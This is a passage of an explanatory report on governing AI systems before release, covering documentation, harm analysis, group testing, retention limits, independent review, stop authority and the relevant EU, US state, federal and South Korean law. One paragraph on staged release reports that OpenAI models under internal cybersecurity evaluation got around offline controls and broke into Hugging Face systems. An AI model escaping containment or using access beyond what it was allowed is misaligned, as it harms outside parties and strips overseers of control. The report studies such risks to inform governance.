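# Governing AI systems before release: documentation, harm analysis, group testing, retention limits, independent review and the power to stop a launch

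## What does it mean to govern an AI system before it is released?

Pre-deployment governance is the set of checks that an AI system must pass before it reaches the public. Six checks make up most of it: a record of the data and the model, an analysis of foreseeable harms, a measurement of performance for each affected group, a limit on how long anyone keeps the data, a review by people who did not build the system, and a named person or body with the power to delay or stop the launch. Proposals for AI governance borrow from older practices in other fields. Drug regulators and aircraft certifiers demand evidence before use, and banks validate their models before relying on them.

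Two organisations usually share the work. The provider, also called the developer, builds the system and puts it on the market. The deployer uses it on or for other people. Either may set up a release gate, a point in development that the system may not pass until it meets stated conditions.

### Checks before release and remedies after it

The alternative is to release a system and deal with harm as it appears, through lawsuits, recalls, fines and orders to withdraw the product. Lawyers call checks beforehand *ex ante* and remedies afterwards *ex post*. Legal systems use both. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) lists duties that apply once a system is live, such as monitoring, reporting serious incidents and controlled decommissioning. Some of the laws that impose those duties also require an assessment in advance.

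The standard comparison of liability and regulation comes from economics. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four factors that should decide between them: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether it would be sued, and how much each approach costs to run. Liability works well where a company understands its product better than any official could, and it is cheap to run because courts deal only with accidents that have happened. Regulation works better where the harm could exceed the injurer's assets, or where victims cannot trace the harm to its source or have each lost too little to sue.

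The case for regulation often applies to AI. Kaminski (2023) points out in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that an opaque system makes it hard to prove what caused a decision, and the expertise needed to argue about causation makes litigation expensive. The harm may also be latent or spread thinly over many people. Checking a system before release avoids the dispute about causation and can change the design for everyone at once.

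The case of the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows how long the other route can take. The chain used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Rite Aid's 'reckless' use of AI facial recognition tech earns 5-year ban*, and the system generated thousands of false matches. The FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that Rite Aid had failed to consider the risk of misidentification and to test or document the system's accuracy before deploying it. False matches were more likely in stores in plurality-Black and Asian communities than in plurality-White ones. The five-year ban came in December 2023, about three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the system. A wrongly flagged shopper had little chance of knowing that the system was also flagging others, let alone that it did so more often in some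 neighbourhoods.

Companies can also treat small fines as a cost of doing business, as Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) point out in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*. They add that banning a product after release can harm its users. When Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT in 2023, many users who had come to depend on them suffered from the bans. Malgieri and Pasquale think the regulator was right to act, but by then both leaving the products in use and withdrawing them risked hurting people. They propose licensing, under which a high-risk system is unlawful until its developer has shown that it is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate and correctable.

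Some harm has no remedy. A person whose facial data leaks cannot change their face as they could a password. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) cannot recall the copies others have made.

There are good arguments that governance before release is not enough. AI systems adapt, draw on changing data and behave differently from one setting to the next, so *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) concludes that even a sophisticated list of risks will miss some of the harms that emerge in use, and that the law must still be able to respond to them. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, reach a similar view from engineering, because a benchmark covers only the model, while many failures come from the data pipeline and other software around it, and users change their behaviour once the system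 is running. They also explain that problems are harder to fix after release, because engineers have to correct a live system too quickly to retrain it in full.

Kaminski raises a different objection, that risk regulation tends to assume the technology will be used and only needs fixing. A benefits agency, for example, may test its software thoroughly without ever having discussed whether it needed the software. Risk regulation also works best for harms that can be counted, can make a policy choice look like a technical one, and usually provides no compensation to injured people.

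How much to do before release therefore depends on the harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, recommends prompt response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast. For harms whose consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing systems before deployment against thresholds that developers and regulators have already set, and keeping rollback and shutdown available afterwards. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment.

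### An example: face matching at a benefits agency

Suppose a public agency pays benefits and wants to confirm online that each claimant is the person shown on the identity document. It buys a face-matching service, a common method for this check, from a software company. The company is the provider and the agency is the deployer. The affected people are the claimants, who did not choose the system and cannot get their benefits elsewhere.

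A claimant photographs an identity card and then their own face. The software turns each face into a template, a list of numbers that describes it, and computes a similarity score for the pair. If the score reaches a threshold, the claim goes ahead; otherwise it waits until a member of staff has looked at it. This is a one-to-one comparison, whereas Rite Aid's system compared each face with a whole database, which is harder because every extra person in the database adds another chance of a false match.

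Unless someone decides otherwise, the system stores both photographs, both templates, the details on the document, the score and the result.

It can go wrong in two ways. A false non-match rejects the real claimant and delays payment to someone who probably applied because they had no money to spare. A false match accepts an impostor, who may collect a benefit in the claimant's name. Raising the match threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

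A hypothetical example shows how the damage can go unnoticed. Suppose 200,000 people claim in a year and 2% of them, or 4,000 people, get a false non-match. That average could combine a rate of 1% for nine-tenths of claimants with a rate of 11% for the remaining tenth, which would mean 1,800 failures in the large group and 2,200 in the small one. Each person affected sees only their own failed photograph and may well blame the lighting.

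### From data collection to launch

Documentation starts when the provider gathers photographs to train the face matcher. A datasheet records how the provider collected them, whom they show and what uses they suit. A model card describes the trained model's intended uses, test results and limits. If the datasheet shows that nearly all the pictures are of people under 60 in good light, whoever analyses the harms can start with possible errors on older people and in poor light.

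In the harm analysis, the agency identifies who could suffer, how, and what it will do about it, and records this in an impact assessment. For face matching, the people at risk might include older claimants with a nine-year-old document photograph, people with darker skin, people with facial injuries, and people with cheap phones. The agency also records the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards such as a staffed counter for people the software rejects.

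Testers use this list to decide what to measure. Group testing means calculating error rates separately for each affected group. Without a harm analysis, testers fall back on whatever labels are in the test data, often sex and age, and miss the problems with injuries and phones. The agency also needs to choose its measure and its pass mark before it sees any results. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for US courts. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer used the same data to argue that the scores met another definition of fairness.

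A retention limit is the longest time the agency or the provider may keep data before deleting it. It also draws on the harm analysis, since theft of the stored templates is a foreseeable harm. The limit should be set before launch, because deletion becomes much harder once copies are in backups and in the provider's next training set. It can conflict with the other checks, since an auditor investigating wrongful rejections needs records of them.

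All of this then goes to an independent reviewer from outside the development team, who may or may not work for the organisation. The reviewer checks whether the documents are accurate and whether the evidence supports a launch, then writes a finding, often with conditions attached.

The finding is useful only if somebody can act on it. Stop authority is the power to delay or prevent a release. Whoever holds it considers the finding at the release gate and decides whether the system goes ahead, goes ahead with changes, or waits. They can, for example, send the provider back to collect more photographs, which means revising the datasheet, the harm analysis and the tests. If nobody has this power, the 11% failure rate is recorded but the service still opens on the planned date.

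The example has two release gates. The software company decides whether the product is fit to sell, and the agency decides whether to switch it on. Even if the product passes the company's gate, the agency still needs to make its own decision, because its claimants, their phones and their documents may differ from those in the company's tests.

### Advice, approval and veto

People use the word "review" for powers of very different strength. An adviser gives an opinion, which the person who wants the launch can overrule. An approver has to agree before the launch can go ahead. The holder of a veto can block the launch, even against the wishes of the project's leaders. Approval and veto are both forms of stop authority, but advice is not. Approval is a weaker check when the approver is the executive who promised the launch date.

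Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. At the benefits agency, a data protection officer might advise, the director of benefits approve, and an audit committee hold a veto.

### Systems that decide about people, and frontier models

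Face matching is one of several kinds of system that decide about individuals, along with software for hiring, credit, policing and medicine. Such a system has one main task, a population that the deployer can describe, and errors that somebody can count. A frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability, is not limited in these ways. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs. The most serious concerns include the model helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or acting in ways its developer did not intend. The people harmed may never have used it. The six checks serve the same purposes for both kinds of system but involve different work.

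| Check | System that decides about individuals | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Datasheet and model card for a stated use | System card on capabilities, safeguards and test results |
| Harm analysis | Impact assessment centred on the people whom the decision affects | Scenarios of misuse and loss of control, with capability thresholds |
| Testing | Error rates for each affected group | Tests for dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat the safeguards, plus group tests for particular uses |
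| Retention limits | Photographs, templates, case files | Training data, users' conversations, logs of the model's actions |
| Independent review | Internal auditor or outside bias auditor | Internal safety group and outside evaluators |
| Stop authority | Head of the deploying body, or a regulator | Executives or the board, at several points from training onwards |

### Release in stages

The agency could release its service in stages. It could first run the software alongside its existing identity checks without acting on the results, then use it at one office, then nationally, deciding before each step whether to proceed. A staged release yields evidence from real claimants while few of them are at risk. It works as a check only if the agency has decided beforehand which results would halt the expansion.

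For frontier models, the type of access also matters. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses government approval modelled on the US regulators of aviation, drugs and nuclear power. It distinguishes between requiring approval for training a model, for releasing its weights, and for offering access through an API. An API lets customers use a model on the developer's own servers, and the developer can shut it off.

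Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*. OpenAI regards the move to internal use as a major change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, staff messages and the company's source code.

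Even that gate can come too late. According to 日本時事新聞, in July 2026 OpenAI models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls that kept them offline and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main one was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a check at public launch would never have applied to it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for a gate during training, with structured safety documentation required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues.

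Outsiders see little of these earlier stages. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that internal use faces limited external oversight. They want developers to disclose what internally used models can do, how staff use them, and which safeguards and decision rules apply. Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Whether a rule covers internal use can depend on how it defines "deploy". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that in most of the cases it examined, the word could extend beyond public or commercial release.

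## Which of these requirements are law, and where?

As of December 2026, no major law requires all six checks for every AI system that could do serious harm. The EU's AI Act comes closest, but its rules for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. Colorado repealed a similar law before it took effect. The White House budget office already requires US federal agencies to test and assess their riskiest uses of AI. California's and New York's laws on frontier models mainly require developers to publish what they do.

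| Regime and start date | Documentation | Harm analysis | Group testing | Keeping data and records | Independent review | Stop authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (December 2027 or August 2028) | Technical file before sale | Risk management; impact assessment by some deployers | Check data for bias; report accuracy for specific groups where appropriate | Minimum period for logs; deletion of sensitive data used in bias work | Outside body for some products and biometric systems; otherwise self-assessment | No sale before conformity assessment; authorities can order withdrawal |
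| Colorado SB 26-189 (January 2027) | Developer informs deployer | None | None | Records for at least three years | None | None before release |
| US federal agencies, M-25-21 (deadline April 2026) | Public inventory of uses | Impact assessment | Testing before use, without a set list of groups | No limit among the minimum practices | Yes, unless waived | Agency must discontinue non-compliant uses |
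| California rules on automated decisions (January 2027) | Notice to consumers | Risk assessment | No general duty | Left to general privacy law | None | None |
| California SB 53 (January 2026) and New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | Published safety framework and model reports | Assessment of catastrophic risk | None | No limit on personal data | Developer discloses any use of outside evaluators | None before release |
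| South Korea AI Basic Act (January 2026) | Records of safety measures | Risk management; impact assessment encouraged | None | Company must keep its safety records | None | Ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation |

Three of the six regimes (the EU, Colorado and South Korea) require organisations to keep records so that investigators can examine them. Limits on how long an organisation may hold personal data come mainly from privacy law.

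### What counts as high-risk in the EU

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act because of what people use it for. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, courts and elections. A provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document that conclusion and register the system. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

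A different rule applies to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. The AI is high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the product must undergo an outside conformity assessment to show that it meets legal requirements before sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this category. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

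Whether the high-risk rules cover the benefits agency's face matcher depends on the wording of Annex III. The annex excludes biometric systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. It includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits, but lawyers could argue over whether an identity check is part of that evaluation. If it is not, the rules would not cover the face matcher, even though it wrongly rejects 11% of one group.

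For systems that do qualify, Articles 9 to 15 set the main requirements:

- **Article 9, risk management:** identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the system, throughout its life.
- **Article 10, data:** use suitable data for training and testing, and examine it for bias.
- **Article 11, technical documentation:** set out before sale how the system complies.
- **Article 12, logs:** build the system to record events automatically.
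- **Article 13, information for deployers:** explain what the system does, how accurate it is and where it fails.
- **Article 14, human oversight:** design the system so that people can monitor, override and stop it.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** reach an appropriate level of each and maintain it.

The provider carries out the conformity assessment itself for most uses in Annex III. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it.

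### Why the EU delayed the rules

The Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start date of the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also moved the start date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number or test. A harmonised European standard is meant to supply that detail, and a provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply. In the recitals to the Omnibus, the European Union also blamed the slow appointment of national authorities and concluded that keeping the 2026 date would have raised costs without justification.

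The European Commission had proposed tying the start date to when the standards were ready. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies can plan around fixed dates, but the standards may not be ready by then, and a second delay is possible.

The exemption for systems already on the market may matter more than the delay. The high-risk rules will apply to those systems only after a significant change in their design. The exemption covers the type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling identical copies without new certification. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale, unassessed, in 2032, while a competitor launched in January 2028 would have to comply from the first day.

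This gives providers a reason to launch early and leave the design alone, even where a redesign would make the system fairer. How much they gain will depend on what counts as a significant change, since many providers retrain their models regularly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design has changed.

### What already applies in the EU

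The delay does not affect the Act's bans on certain practices, most of which have applied since February 2025. The Omnibus added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A provider breaches these bans if it releases a system for either purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. In practice, a company now has to consider this misuse and guard against it before releasing an image generator.

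The EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs to this group. EU data protection law also requires an impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. The benefits agency would probably need one for its face matcher, regardless of what the AI Act requires.

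The Omnibus also made group testing easier. Developers often lack data on ethnicity or health because privacy law restricts its use. Providers and deployers may now process such data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but they must keep it tightly secured and delete it afterwards. The new provision permits this work for systems outside the high-risk category but does not require it.

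### Colorado's repealed law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial change. A company that met these requirements would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the state could have tried to rebut that presumption. The law firm Proskauer, in *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), called the Act the most comprehensive AI law in the country.

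Businesses objected to the cost and breadth of these duties, and the legislature postponed their start to 30 June 2026. In March, a working group set up by Governor Jared Polis proposed substantial changes, StateScoop (2026) reported. On 9 April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued. According to *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, xAI argued that the Act would violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to make their models' outputs conform to the state's preferred views.

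The Justice Department joined the case on different grounds, alleging that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. That argument could apply well beyond Colorado, since group testing measures those same differences. No court ruled on it. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court decided xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported. On 14 May Polis signed the bill that repealed and replaced the Act. The lawsuit probably hastened the repeal, but the working group had proposed its changes before xAI sued.

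### What Colorado kept

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to technology that "materially influences" decisions made from 1 January 2027 in employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. Developers must tell deployers about the intended uses, the kinds of training data and the known limits. Deployers must tell people that they use the technology and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain its role. The person can then ask for incorrect data to be corrected and for a human review, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

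The new law drops the risk programme, the impact assessment and the duty of care, and it doesn't require a test before launch. It also exempts many health-care organisations and medical devices. Its exclusion for fraud prevention mentions identity verification, so the benefits agency's face matcher would probably be exempt again. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

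Critics of the 2024 Act argue that discrimination was already illegal and that annual assessments add paperwork whether or not a system does harm. The new law supports part of that argument by confirming that both developers and deployers can be liable under the state's anti-discrimination laws. It also voids contracts that shift a company's liability for its own discrimination to someone else. Business groups still consider the new law too demanding. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, and complained that the state had not estimated the cost of compliance.

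The argument for the old duties is that a single rejection does not reveal a pattern, as the face matcher illustrates. Under the new law, a rejected applicant can ask for a human review, but nobody has to calculate whether the software rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones. Without that figure, a discrimination claim is hard to bring. Consumer groups are also worried about the new law's implementing rules. The privacy organisation EPIC told the state in October 2026 that deployers could use provisions in the drafts to evade responsibility.

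The defenders have the better argument on detection. We don't know whether Colorado's assessments would have exposed such patterns, because no company ever had to complete one under the Act.

### US federal agencies

Federal agencies must follow M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), although it is not a statute. The memorandum applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety.

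For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment and have someone independent review it. The agency must also monitor for adverse effects, train the staff involved, provide a fail-safe, offer an appeal and collect feedback from users. If a use does not comply, the agency must discontinue it. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, and must report the waiver to OMB.

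Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. The news site FedScoop contacted 28 of them and reported mixed results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others from deployment. NASA told reporters that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.

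Agencies took some AI systems out of the requirements by reclassifying them. The Department of Energy changed two AI office assistants from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These changes may well be correct, since an office assistant rarely decides anyone's rights, but each agency judges its own software. FedScoop found only one waiver in use, at the Department of Energy, which exempted a document search tool from independent review.

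The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had posted no updated inventory. Homeland Security officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against a database. The deadline led several agencies to stop or withdraw systems, but it produced no public evidence that Mobile Fortify, one of the most sensitive uses of AI in government, complied.

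### California, New York and South Korea

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover fewer systems than Colorado's law because they apply only to technology that substantially replaces human judgement, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. A system is out of scope if a human reviewer understands its output, considers other information and has the power to change the decision. For systems in scope, businesses must explain the technology in advance and offer either an opt-out or a human appeal, with some exceptions. A separate part of the regulations requires businesses to complete a risk assessment before they start using such a system, and gives them until the end of 2027 to assess existing uses.

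California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not set a risk level at which a developer must withhold a model.

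The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition of amendments, which dropped the prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Illinois has added a yearly independent audit in its own safety law, according to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). New York City separately requires bias audits of some hiring tools.

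South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring, lending and public services must manage risks, provide human oversight and keep records of these measures. They need only make an effort to carry out an impact assessment, although public bodies are to favour products that have one. Developers of the largest models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

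### Could Washington override the states?

A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House proposed a legislative framework in March 2026, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). The Colorado lawsuit was the first case in which the federal government tried to invalidate a state law under that policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so a general override needs Congress.

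Two drafts would set a federal standard. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a House proposal to override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording threatens SB 53 and the RAISE Act more directly than Colorado's law, which mostly concerns how organisations use AI.

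*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The White House accord that six companies later joined is voluntary and does not change state law. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the Colorado and California rules to start on 1 January.

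## What must be written down about the data and the model?

A benefits agency that buys a face matcher can't tell from the program whose photographs the provider used or how the tests went. Documentation allows checks by people who did not build the system, such as the deployer, an auditor, a regulator or a rejected claimant's lawyer. The provider has to write much of it during development, because a year later nobody may remember why an engineer threw out a batch of photographs.

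### Datasheets

Manufacturers of electronic components supply datasheets that give each part's test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for data in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They wrote seven groups of questions and tried them on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people released in 2007 for research on face matching. Their answers show what problems each group of questions can reveal.

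Questions about motivation cover who made the dataset, why they made it, and who paid for it. The answers help prevent people from using the data for purposes its creators didn't intend. The faces dataset, for example, was created to study how well software matches pairs of photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions.

Composition means what the dataset contains, including known errors and the groups of people it covers. The usual mistake is to train or test on people unlike those the system will be used on. In the faces dataset, 77.5% of the people were male, 83.5% were White and fewer than 2% were aged 20 or under. The creators had no such figures when they released it. Other researchers produced them later by paying crowdworkers to judge the photographs.

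The collection questions cover how the creators got the data and whether the people in it consented. Software had gathered the faces from news websites, and nobody had asked the people shown.

Preprocessing, which includes cleaning and labelling, can remove people without anyone noticing. The faces dataset includes only faces that an automatic detector found. Gebru and colleagues warn that the detector may make more errors for some ages or races, and that it picked up few side views. Software tested on this dataset could therefore score well partly because the dataset leaves out the hardest photographs.

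Under uses, the creators list tasks that the data does not suit. For the faces dataset, they rule out high-stakes tasks such as law enforcement, which a police force comparing accuracy scores would want to know. Distribution covers licences and other restrictions, so that a company does not build a product on data it has no right to use. Newspapers own the copyright in the faces dataset's photographs, and the dataset has no licence. Maintenance covers who corrects errors, how users hear about changes, and whether the data has a retention limit. Without this information, a user could keep using a copy with wrongly matched pairs that the creators have since listed.

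Gebru and colleagues changed the questions after product teams at two large technology companies tried them. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were in a separate section, so the researchers moved those questions into the other sections. They also took lawyers' advice to stop asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and to ask for the relevant facts instead.

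Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. Some answers are also matters of judgement. Their example datasheet rates the risk of harm from the faces dataset as minimal because the photographs were already public. Some of the people in the photographs might disagree, but they have a written claim to challenge.

Documentation for language data must answer some extra questions. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, by Bender and Friedman, raises the concern that developers may build technology with data from one population and use it on another. The current version of their form, in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024), has entries for the language varieties in the data, the people who spoke or wrote it, and the annotators who labelled it. If all the annotators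 speak one dialect, for example, they may label ordinary remarks in another as rude, and the model will learn to do the same.

### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed documenting the finished model as well, in a one- to two-page record with nine fields.

| Field | What the developer records | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version and type of model | Relying on tests of an older version |
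| Intended use | Suitable tasks and users, and uses to avoid | Using a smile detector to judge emotions |
| Factors | Groups, cameras and conditions that may affect accuracy, and which of them the developer tested | Skipping a group because the test data had no label for it |
| Metrics | Error measures and decision thresholds, with reasons | Reporting only the most flattering measure |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and reasons for choosing them | Testing only easy cases |
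| Training data | The same details, or at least the mix of groups | Training on the wrong population |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Trusting an average that hides a high error rate |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and safeguards | Launching before anyone has considered who could be hurt |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps and further tests needed | Assuming that the model works for an untested group |

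The "factors" field lists the factors likely to affect a model's performance and the factors actually tested. In their sample card for a smile detector, Mitchell and colleagues listed race, skin type and lighting among the factors likely to matter. They tested only gender and age, because their public dataset of celebrity photographs had labels for those. A buyer can see from the card that nobody has checked how well the detector works on darker skin.

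The second sample card in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" covers a model that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did much better. A card for one version can therefore mislead people who use another.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a model card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it. They think standard forms are unlikely to prevent misleading results soon, and they recommend combining cards with outside audits.

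### A datasheet for the face matcher

The provider of the benefits agency's face matcher might fill in a short datasheet like this one. The figures are invented.

| Question group | Entry |
|---|---|
| Motivation | To train software that compares a new photograph with the one on an identity document. The provider paid for the work. |
| Composition | 600,000 photographs of 150,000 adults, of whom 4% are over 60. No labels for skin tone or facial injuries. |
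| Collection | 110,000 people joined a paid study and agreed to the training of face-matching software. The other 40,000 were customers of a photo-printing app that the provider had bought. They had agreed only to storage and printing. |
| Preprocessing | A face detector rejected another 18,000 photographs. Nobody checked whom they showed. |
| Uses | Comparing one person with one document. Not suitable for searching a database, or for children. |
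| Distribution | The data stays inside the company. |
| Maintenance | A named manager handles corrections and requests to withdraw. |

The project should stop at the collection entry. The app's customers handed over their pictures for printing, and EU data protection law restricts the reuse of personal data for an incompatible purpose and gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify people. If the provider had already trained the model on the photographs, deleting them would not be enough. The provider would probably have to train a new model on the other 110,000 people or ask the app's customers for permission. If someone had answered the collection questions before training began, the provider could have left those photographs out.

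The shortage of older people is less serious on its own. The dataset still includes 6,000 of them, and a model can work well for a group that makes up a small part of its training data. But if a third of the agency's claimants are over 60, the agency should insist on a test with enough older people before it opens the service. Someone should also spend an afternoon looking through a sample of the 18,000 rejected photographs.

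### What EU law requires

Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data behind high-risk systems. Providers must manage how they collect data and where it comes from and, for personal data, consider "the original purpose of the data collection" (activeMind.legal, *Article 10*). The printing app's customers would be relevant here. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page calls for datasets that are "relevant, representative, and free of errors". The legal text sets a looser standard, requiring data to be sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the intended purpose.

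Annex IV lists what the provider must put in the technical file. Where relevant, the file must include "datasheets" that describe the training data, where it came from, how the provider obtained and selected it, and how staff labelled and cleaned it, according to the European Commission's *Annex 4* page. *TechOps* (2025) offers templates for this documentation. The file is for the authorities and any outside assessor, so a rejected claimant would not normally see it.

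Providers of general-purpose models must give different readers different amounts of detail about their data. For regulators, they must record the data's type and provenance, the number of data points, and how they obtained, selected and filtered the data, according to the copy of Annex XI published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Annex XII entitles companies that build products on the model to less detail, covering the data's type and provenance and how the provider curated it. The public gets a summary of the training content. In its July 2025 template for that summary, the European Commission asks providers to name the large public datasets they used and, for material scraped from the web, to list the top 10% of domains by volume, though smaller companies may list fewer.

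The template does not ask developers to describe web-scale data item by item, which, as they point out, nobody can do because a model may learn from billions of pages. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) made a similar compromise in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI companies on what they disclose. They now ask for only the five largest sources of each kind of data, because companies had disclosed nothing on several topics in earlier editions.

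A list of the largest sources still leaves a lot out. A photographer could learn that a provider had scraped the site that hosts her pictures, but not whether it had used them. Small sources may not appear at all, and some may contain the most private material. Gebru and colleagues point out that people who assemble data from the web often have no way to ask for consent or to find out who is in it. Admitting this in a datasheet warns the next user, though it does not solve the problem.

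### California's AB 2013 and trade secrets

California's AB 2013 has applied since January 2026 to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" of their training data for systems released or substantially changed since 2022. It must cover, among other things:

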